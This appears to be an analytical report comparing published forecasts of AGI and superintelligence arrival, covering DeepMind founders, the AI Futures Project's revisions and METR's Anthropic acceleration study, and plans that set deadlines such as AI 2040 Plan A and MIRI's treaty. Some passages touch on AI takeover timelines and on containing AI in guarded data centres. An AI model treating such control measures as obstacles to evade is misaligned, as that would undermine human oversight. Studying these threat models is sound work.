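The plan gives no median date for AGI. Genewein and colleagues think the mean or median prediction "may not be very informative for decision-making", because small uncertainties grow quickly when progress may be exponential or faster. Without a median, though, the plan is harder to compare with others, and its entry has to stay blank.

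### How the milestones compare with SAR and TED-AI

Minimal AGI is well below TED-AI, since it only has to match what most people can do. It is also less skilled than a SAR at AI research, which most people can't do at all. But a SAR could still arrive first, because it could have gaps that are irrelevant to AI research and that Legg's teams of testers would find within a day. Legg's date for minimal AGI is therefore not a lower limit on the date for a SAR.

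Exceptional AGI is somewhat less capable than TED-AI. In a field with 10,000 specialists, a system at the 99th percentile could have 100 people ahead of it, while a TED-AI would have to beat the best of them. Exceptional AGI also only has to cover "a wide range" of tasks, rather than "virtually all" of them. An Exceptional AGI is broader than a SAR but may be slightly worse at AI research, because a SAR has to compete with the world's best researchers.

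Hassabis's AGI and Legg's full AGI are both close to TED-AI. They could be a little easier to reach, because they only have to match the best human minds, while TED-AI has to outperform today's top experts. But they could require more originality than TED-AI if the Einstein test is taken literally, because it isn't clear that any of today's top experts would have found general relativity in 1915.

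| Statement | Nearest reference milestone | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, Minimal AGI, November 2026 | Below TED-AI; could come before or after SAR | 65% before 2028; median in the second half of 2027 |
| Legg, full AGI, December 2025 | About TED-AI | Roughly the end of 2030 to the end of 2033 |
| Hassabis, AGI, October 2026 | About TED-AI | Expected between October 2028 and October 2029; no probability |
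| Shah and colleagues, Exceptional AGI, April 2025 | Somewhat below TED-AI; broader than SAR | Plausible by 2030; no median |

### What a single headline gets wrong

Headlines usually leave out the definition of AGI. Kanchwala's headline predicts AGI "Within Three Years", but Kanchwala explains in the article what Hassabis means by AGI and warns that other people who give similar dates define it differently. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) uses the early end of the same range ("as early as 2028") and describes the system as close to human level, which sounds more like minimal AGI.

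Published figures suggest that Google DeepMind's founders disagree about dates, but someone who saw that headline next to one about Legg's 50% chance by 2028 would naturally conclude that they agree on 2028, because both milestones are called AGI. For the kind of system Hassabis describes, Legg's dates start at the end of 2030, between one and five years after Hassabis's. Some of this difference may come from the ten months between their statements.

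Combining the statements can also create a false trend. In order of publication, the dates are 2030, 2028 to 2029, and before 2028, but the first was for planning and the last is for an easier milestone than the one before it. They therefore don't show that the company brought its forecast forward by more than two years in 19 months. To see how views have changed, readers have to follow one person's forecasts for one milestone, as with Legg's move from 50% to 65%.

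None of these people claimed to be giving the company's forecast. The DeepMind Institute, the platform that Legg and Hassabis launched, tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view, and Hassabis gave his date in a personal interview. A comparison of forecasts should list Legg and Hassabis separately and leave the company's median blank.

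## The AI Futures Project's dates for coders, researchers and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easier to compare with one another than any company's. Its members each publish separate dates for several milestones and revise them in public every few months. A reader can see how far apart one person places the milestones and how that person's date for each has changed. Even so, several newspapers misreported the group's forecasts in January 2026 by mixing up authors, milestones and kinds of date.

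### The story's dates and its authors' dates

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in September and superintelligence by the end of the year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland attributes this speed to a feedback loop in which AI that is better at research builds better AI, which then does research faster still. In the scenario, software progress in early 2026 is already 1.5 times as fast with AI as it would be with people alone.

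*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, gave later medians for SC, with Lifland at 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic at 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The two versions of his model had given 2027 and 2028, but he moved his own median later because he thought the model might rest on confused thinking or leave something out. He then added a year to get 2031 for TED-AI, which the group treats as AGI.

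The story's year, 2027, was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, his median for AGI had moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, and the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The story's date therefore differs from Kokotajlo's median partly because his median changed while the team was writing.

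### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

The project replaced SC with an easier headline milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called SC "similar but somewhat stronger".

The 2025 supplement gives an idea of how much stronger SC is than AC. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time needed to get from AI that could do a company's coding at human cost and speed to AI that met SC's requirements for speed and number of copies. Jurkovic's median was 6 months and Lifland's was 6.9, both at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch's forecasters gave 13.5 months. The gap between AC and SC should be shorter, because an AC also has to work within a limited share of the company's computing power. On Lifland's figures, switching from SC to AC should have made his coding date at most about seven months earlier.

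His date moved later instead, because the group had also rebuilt its model. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed a large part of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

A coding error had exaggerated the same effect in one of the old models. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when SC arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, the extra speed would be the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, or 0.87, for a total speed of 1.87. The code instead interpolated the total speeds and got the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, or 3.06. This mistake alone shifted the model's median date for SC by about nine months.

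### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

The table gives each author's own median, not the output of the model. The last column subtracts the coding date from the TED-AI date.

| Forecast | Author | Coding | SAR | TED-AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 (SC) | | 2028 | Under a year |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 (SC) | | 2031 | 1 year |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (AC) | | December 2030 | About 1 year |
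| January 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 (AC) | | January 2035 | About 3 years |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (AC) | | About mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 (AC) | | About mid-2033 | About 3 years |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2027 (AC) | End of 2028 | About the start of 2029 | Just over 1 year |
| August 2026 | Lifland | January 2030 (AC) | | About the start of 2033 | About 3 years |
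| August 2026 | Halstead | January 2029 (AC) | | | |
| 10 November 2026 | All authors | | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | |

Some of these entries are approximate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote only that their TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier. A reader commented that Kokotajlo's August TED-AI median was less than two and a half years away, or before late February 2029. It can hardly be earlier than his SAR median at the end of 2028, since a system better than top experts at virtually everything should also be able to do AI research. Lifland replied that the difference between his dates and Kokotajlo's had stayed about the same. That difference had been roughly four years, so his own TED-AI median would be around the start of 2033.

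Kokotajlo had two main reasons for his April revision. He cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon that an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant, cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. So a good part of the revision came from his new judgement of what an AC requires.

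In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was 5 months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an April survey. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, the formula would put AC in spring 2030.

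His published median of November 2027 was earlier than May 2028 because the full model lets growth speed up as AI automates more of the work. He also considered that he got similar dates for AC from three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues found this agreement somewhat encouraging. They acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they had mostly tried to choose them without looking at the results.

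The meaning of the dates also changed in August. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear about whether their earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of them had assumed the forecasts did not, although the group's supplementary material implied that they did. Since August, all the forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Small differences between the April and August dates could therefore come from this new condition.

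### Why Lifland's gap is longer than Kokotajlo's

Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates about two years earlier. Each forecaster's gap between AC and TED-AI stayed nearly the same, at about one year for Kokotajlo and about three for Lifland. Converting an AC date into a TED-AI date therefore depends on whose forecast it is.

In January, Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, half the model's gap of about six. He explains in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that his AC median was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his TED-AI median a year and a half earlier. He made the TED-AI date earlier because the model leaves out two ways AI could speed up progress, by automating research on computer hardware and by automating the wider economy.

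Brendan Halstead adjusted the gap within the simulations. He capped it at two, five or ten years in some runs and left it unlimited in others, to allow for AI that helps design and make chips. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum gap of six months, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out.

The difference between two medians is also only a rough guide to the expected wait. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years. TED-AI is an easier milestone than superintelligence, so his median wait from AC to TED-AI must have been under three years, possibly well under.

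### How newspapers misread the January forecasts

The new model attracted press coverage in January 2026, including a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The expert was Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors and named the publications that had made each one:

- *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone arriving in 2027.
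- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the authors' old mode with the new model's output. *The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four publications treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's settings.

The coding dates illustrate this effect. The old mode was 2027, and the new model's median with Lifland's settings was late 2030. (The website's default date came from a slightly different calculation, which set every input to its median.) Someone who attributes both dates to Kokotajlo will conclude that he delayed his forecast by about three and a half years. The table compares this apparent delay with the changes in each author's own medians, treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

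| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode for SC against the model's AC date with Lifland's settings | 2027 | Late 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for coding | 2028 | Late 2029 | About 1.5 years |
| Lifland's median for coding | 2030 | Early 2032 | A little over 1.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

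Only about a year and a half of the apparent three-and-a-half-year shift in Kokotajlo's coding date remains. The real shift was slightly larger, because his 2025 date was for SC and his 2026 date was for the easier AC. Allowing seven months for that difference would raise the shift to about two years.

The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their dates later, and for TED-AI the change was substantial. Their mistake was easy to make because the project had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The project conceded this and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. His coding date soon moved earlier again, and by April his median for AC was mid-2028, about the same as his median for SC a year before.

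Even the project's own history of its forecasts does not always use the same milestone. It shows Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moving from 2070, as of 2018, to 2027 by December 2022 and then to the end of 2030 in January 2026. But the November 2020 entry is based on a statement about a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry on an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. The series is therefore good evidence that his expectations moved by decades, but weaker evidence for any change of a year or two.

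### What METR measured at Anthropic

The November revision came less than three months after the August one and was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, all the authors expected it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down a lot. Lifland now expected SAR at least two years before January 2030, his earlier median for AC, which is an easier milestone.

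Their biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

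METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Before October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Afterwards they rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

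METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives the same number:

AI-driven pace = 1 + AI's share × (total pace − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The next table shows how much the result depends on the two inputs. The 50% share is an illustration, roughly the minimum for a majority.

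| Total pace compared with the past | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 50% | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Lifland and colleagues' 1.7 covers only AI's contribution to the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gives a figure of about 1.7, but that is an earlier estimate of Anthropic's total pace, which includes every cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised this estimate to 1.9.

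### Why a pace of 1.7 changed the forecasts so much

*AI 2027* has no chart of overall progress to compare with METR's estimate, so the group used a model to approximate the story's trend. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the speed-up due to AI reaches 1.7 around April 2027 in that approximation. By this measure, real progress was five months ahead of the story in November 2026. In August, the group's broader comparison had put progress at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. That comparison averaged many predictions, while the November one used only the speed-up due to AI, so the two could differ on whether real progress is ahead of the story.

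Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why, using a doubling of the pace as her example. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of the boost to algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra arrives at 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

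By the same reasoning, if algorithms supplied half of past progress, they would need to improve roughly 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That takes nearly six times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a larger boost, of about 12 times, from the company's internal models. People tend to overestimate such boosts, but the two figures are not wildly different.

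METR's finding also conflicted with the group's own model. The December 2025 version had given later dates largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before full automation. By August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, the speed-ups assumed in the December version were too small.

### Six routes to a SAR date

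Lifland and colleagues then estimated SAR in several ways. The research index in the table is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations with an AI-driven pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
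| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI's improvements to software feed on themselves | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about sixteen months, and most fall in 2027. This agreement is weaker support for the dates than it seems, because the methods share much of their evidence. They rely on METR's estimates or on other figures from inside Anthropic, so an error in those figures could shift several of the dates in the same direction. Some of the simple methods also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

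The earliest date is the hardest to trust. It comes from the few simulations that produced a result that was very unlikely under the model. Keeping only those simulations is right if the model's structure is sound and only its settings were too cautious, but it doesn't fix a wrong structure. The group looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions. Also requiring the simulations to match a lower AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later.

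In the typical simulation that the group kept, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Epoch AI's test is some evidence against this, because two models failed to match a recent human training technique. In August, Halstead mentioned unpublished preliminary results from a new organisation, P-Zero Research, in which the model Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. But those results covered tasks with checkable answers, and a large part of a SAR's work is judging which idea to pursue when nobody can check the answer.

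### Weaknesses in the evidence

Outsiders can't check the most important step, the 80% share. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern. But the public chart supports only the total pace of 1.9, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence for the 80% share, and therefore for the 1.7. METR says this evidence often had several plausible readings.

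METR's access is still a reason to take the guess seriously, and METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 凤凰网, METR also thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

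Tadepalli thinks another likely cause of the acceleration is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but he argues that this leaves out compute for experiments. If experiment compute accounted for enough of the change to bring AI's share down to 50%, the AI-driven pace would be 1.45.

Another problem is that the benchmarks consist mostly of well-defined tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either. This is a stronger objection to the SAR dates, which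 assume that progress on benchmarks carries over to open-ended research, than to METR's estimate. It does not refute that estimate, because a model can be much worse at messy work than at benchmarks and still be improving twice as fast as before.

The group's forecast for TED-AI has the least support. Tadepalli points out that METR's report, which is about automating AI research, contains no evidence on whether a SAR would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in other fields. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Continued acceleration depends on whether AI's improvements to itself are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more, even without extra computing power.

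Under the rules for coding dates, the November forecast for SAR is coded as a median no later than the end of 2027. If the 35–65% range for TED-AI reflects differences between the forecasters, some of their medians fall before the end of 2027 and others after it. Both entries should note that the forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. The forecasters want such a slowdown, and had already published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments agree to one.

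## Plans that set deadlines instead of forecasting arrival

The AI Futures Project, whose members now expect a SAR in 2027, has also published a plan with 2040 in its title. The two years are compatible because 2040 is when the governments in the plan allow superintelligence, not when the group expects it. Other proposals for slowing or stopping AI contain similar numbers, such as the length of a ban, which are recommendations rather than forecasts. Readers who want an arrival date have to infer it from these recommendations, some of which imply nothing about one.

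### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project gave *AI 2040* the subtitle "Plan A" because the document is "a recommendation, not a prediction". It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and "delay the creation of superintelligence to 2040". In the story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the plan's chapters. The main steps are these:

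| Year in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the US election |
| 2029 | The US and China agree to cooperate, declare their AI chips and pause all new training |
| 2030 | Training restarts under joint rules, with almost all AI research open to inspection |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries pause again |
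| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful scale-up to superintelligence resumes |

Under the plan, a rising cap limits what AI can do between 2030 and 2035. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but is not one of its six listed authors, explains the cap in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies keep training AI, but in data centres that both countries can inspect, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability at the same time and at the same rate. They stop at the level of top human experts because their main safeguard is to keep AI locked inside guarded data centres, which would not work for a superintelligence.

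The governments delay TED-AI by about five years and superintelligence by ten. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes a passage that puts the two milestones only two months apart on the plan's default path, where nobody intervenes, so TED-AI would have arrived in late 2029 or in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, confirm that the pause in the mid-2030s is at TED-AI. The plan's date for AGI, in the group's own sense, is therefore 2035 rather than 2040.

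The title also depends on a strict definition of superintelligence. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo defined it as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. The AI of 2035 already nearly fits that description. The year 2040 makes sense only under the group's written definition, which requires superintelligence to be far better than the best human.

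### Where the ten years come from

Alexander gives several reasons for not delaying much longer than the plan does. Treaties break down. The nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the one with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so hardware small enough to hide could eventually train a dangerous AI. Alexander concludes that the countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

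The difficulty of alignment is the reason not to choose a much shorter delay. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, and that he wasn't sure a decade would be enough. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could finish in a few years, if people could build them first.

None of these arguments depends much on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. With 2028 as the default arrival year, the same reasoning would presumably have led to a delay of similar length and an earlier year in the title.

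Even within the plan, 2040 is not a firm deadline. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander, speaking for himself, writes that the story reaches superintelligence soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long.

### Why neither 2040 nor 2030 is the group's forecast

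Recording 2040 as the AI Futures Project's forecast for superintelligence would place it ten years later than the plan's own default. The plan's authors also don't expect governments to follow it. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at between 25% and 50%. Rodriguez and Cox report a slightly higher range, 5–20%, for Plan A or something like it.

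Even if governments adopted the plan, 2040 would not be the natural forecast. In a supplement that Hamamoto describes, Lifland estimated the time from an Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over the world. His median was about six years if the United States attempted Plan A from early 2029, and about one year in a race. The plan would add roughly five years, half the delay in the story. The comparison is loose, because AI might be able to take over before it met the group's definition of superintelligence.

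The default year, 2030, is a scenario date. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors were uncertain about timing and wanted their scenarios to have different default years, and they had already used 2027. He expected superintelligence before 2030, though 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. A table can therefore list 2030 as Larsen's estimate but not as the group's.

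It is unclear which milestone Larsen's entry refers to. Kokotajlo gave Larsen's median while talking about superintelligence, whereas Hamamoto describes the default year as the one in which AI research would become fully automatic. Both could happen in 2030 on a path as fast as the plan's, but someone who expects a longer gap between them would need to know which one Larsen meant.

The 2029 agreement is another scenario date, not advice to wait until then. Kokotajlo said he might regret that nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

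Hamamoto also warns that Plan A's 2040 could be confused with Masayoshi Son's. Five days after the plan came out, Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, presented his vision of a 2040 "ASI Economy" in which AI accounts for about 20% of world output. A search for "AI 2040" finds both, but Son's date is for an economic effect in a company's outlook and is unrelated to Plan A's.

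### The twenty years in A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, described it in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish beyond it. The first of the plan's three phases, Phase 0, consists of institutions, laws and policies for countries to adopt immediately. ControlAI writes that these measures, if governments carry them out correctly, "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years".

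In the introduction to *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI describes the milestone broadly, warning that nobody has a method for controlling "an entity with greater intelligence than us". The phrase doesn't list tasks or specify how far the entity must surpass the best human, so it could describe anything from TED-AI upwards.

The twenty years are an estimate of how long the measures would hold. They end in October 2044 if counted from publication. If they start when countries adopt the measures, a ban that began in January 2028 would last until January 2048. Superintelligence would not necessarily arrive on either date, because governments could renew the ban or the technology could need another thirty years of research.

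The ban would be pointless if superintelligence were impossible before 2044, so proposing it implies a more than negligible chance of arrival by then if nobody intervened. But like OpenAI's "could arrive this decade", this is consistent with a chance of 30% or 95%, so the median arrival date could be before or after 2044.

The demand for immediate action is only weak evidence of when ControlAI expected superintelligence to arrive. ControlAI may have expected it within a few years, but the introduction gives another reason for haste, which is that developers can't predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before they make it. If that is right, any large training run could produce something more capable than its developers intended, so it makes sense to act early even if the most likely arrival date is far off.

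Plan A gives both the length of its delay and the default date it starts from, so a reader can subtract the delay from 2040 to get 2030. *A Narrow Path* gives a period of twenty years but no default date, and subtracting twenty years from 2044 only gives its year of publication. Its entry is "possible by October 2044 without a ban; no median".

### Aguirre's A-G-I

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, so that nobody builds AGI or superintelligence. He published the essay on 5 March, one day before the date on Anthropic's submission to the White House. Unlike ControlAI, he includes odds on arrival, but he takes them from other people.

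He reads the letters of AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and sometimes writes them with hyphens to make the point. A full A-G-I has three properties, each at or above the level of the most capable people:

- autonomy, or independence of action
- generality, or breadth and adaptability
- intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks

The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence matters because it would let AI replace workers outright. A program that plays chess better than anyone is intelligent in Aguirre's sense but not general, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre's full AGI could do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which makes it about as demanding a standard as TED-AI. He also lists a "weak" AGI that performs at the average human level. His examples include OpenAI's o1,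 a 2024 model, so AGI by that definition had arrived before he published the essay.

Aguirre reports that forecasters with good records give AGI, "by some definition", a 25% chance of arriving "within 1-2 years" and a 50% chance for "2-5 years". He refers readers to Metaculus, a forecasting site he co-founded, which has separate questions for weak and full AGI.

The ranges can be read as pairs of answers, with the shorter time for weak AGI and the longer one for full AGI. Full AGI would then have a 25% chance of arriving by March 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2030. Alternatively, "2-5 years" could be a period that contains half of the probability, with a 25% chance of arrival in the first two years and another 50 percentage points over the following three. If those 50 points are spread evenly, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after three and a half years, in September 2028.

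Reading the figures as pairs of answers is more plausible, because Aguirre cites two questions and because "within 1-2 years" would be an odd way to describe a period that excludes the first year. This reading gives a median of about March 2030 for full AGI. But that median comes from Metaculus forecasters, and the phrase "by some definition" signals that their milestone may not match Aguirre's combination of three properties. A strict comparison would therefore list no date of his own for that combination, only a secondhand date of about March 2030.

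His own statements are less precise. He writes that experts' estimates of the time until AI exceeds the full range of human abilities have fallen to single-digit years, "if we continue our present course". This is conditional, like the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts, since his essay urges governments to change course. For planning, he also gives odds on how AI will acquire each ability it lacked when he wrote: 10% by scaling up current methods alone, 85% by combining them with other known techniques and 5% by using new ones. These odds support his view that AI is on track to surpass people, but he attaches no years to them.

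Aguirre gives no date for superintelligence, which he defines as AI that far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise. He describes feedback loops through which AI speeds up its own development. The slowest, in which success attracts money for better hardware, takes years, and the loop in which AI builds its own tools takes days or weeks. For the last, in which AI improves itself without people, he lists the timescale as "Unknown". He thinks AGI would probably lead to superintelligence unless people prevented it, but he does not say how soon. A coder who also entered 2030 for superintelligence would therefore be assuming the length of time between the two milestones.

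### MIRI's halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for an international halt. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until "proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented (i.e., potentially decades)". "Decades" refers to how long the world might need to make superintelligence safe, which would be the same whether superintelligence was otherwise two years away or thirty. "Premature" in the title likewise means before the safeguards are ready, rather than before a particular year.

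MIRI had set out the case for a halt six months earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It compared several ways the world could handle AI, including light regulation like today's and countries holding one another back through sabotage. It judged that all of them carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except building an "off switch" and using it to halt development. The report calls for urgent action, but urgency depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how soon it might come. Someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone could reasonably call for urgent action whether they put the chance of it arriving within five years at 5% or 80%.

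The right entry for MIRI's case for a halt is "no date", because it gives no period from which to estimate one. OpenAI's Superalignment deadline gave a period of four years, from which one could estimate a median arrival date after assuming a level of risk.

A forecast that somebody at MIRI has given in an interview or a post is a poor substitute for the missing arrival date. That person may have been dating a different milestone, or speaking years before the treaty was drafted. One employee's date is also poor evidence of what an institute believes, because colleagues can disagree widely. According to Hamamoto, when *AI 2027* was finished, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. A personal forecast can still go into the comparison under that person's name, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's "good chance" did.

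Adding someone else's forecast to the proposal would also misrepresent its argument. A treaty needs support from governments that disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, and an argument based on the danger can persuade people with very different forecasts. If the proposal were tied to a forecast of 2030, for example, it would look mistaken if that year passed without superintelligence, even though its reasoning would be unaffected.

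The treaty's drafters accept that governments won't adopt it right away, and they describe stages that would lead up to it. But this is a judgement about politics, and it would hold even if superintelligence were very close.

### How different forecasts lead to the same deadline

Coded by the usual procedure, the four proposals give these entries:

| Proposal | Prominent number | What the number measures | Entry for arrival |
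|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | 2040 | When governments in a story allow superintelligence | Scenario date of 2030; no group median |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | How long a ban should hold | Possible by October 2044; no median |
| Aguirre | 25% and 50% | Other people's odds on AGI | Full AGI about March 2030, at second hand; superintelligence, no date |
| MIRI's treaty | "Potentially decades" | How long a halt might last | No date |

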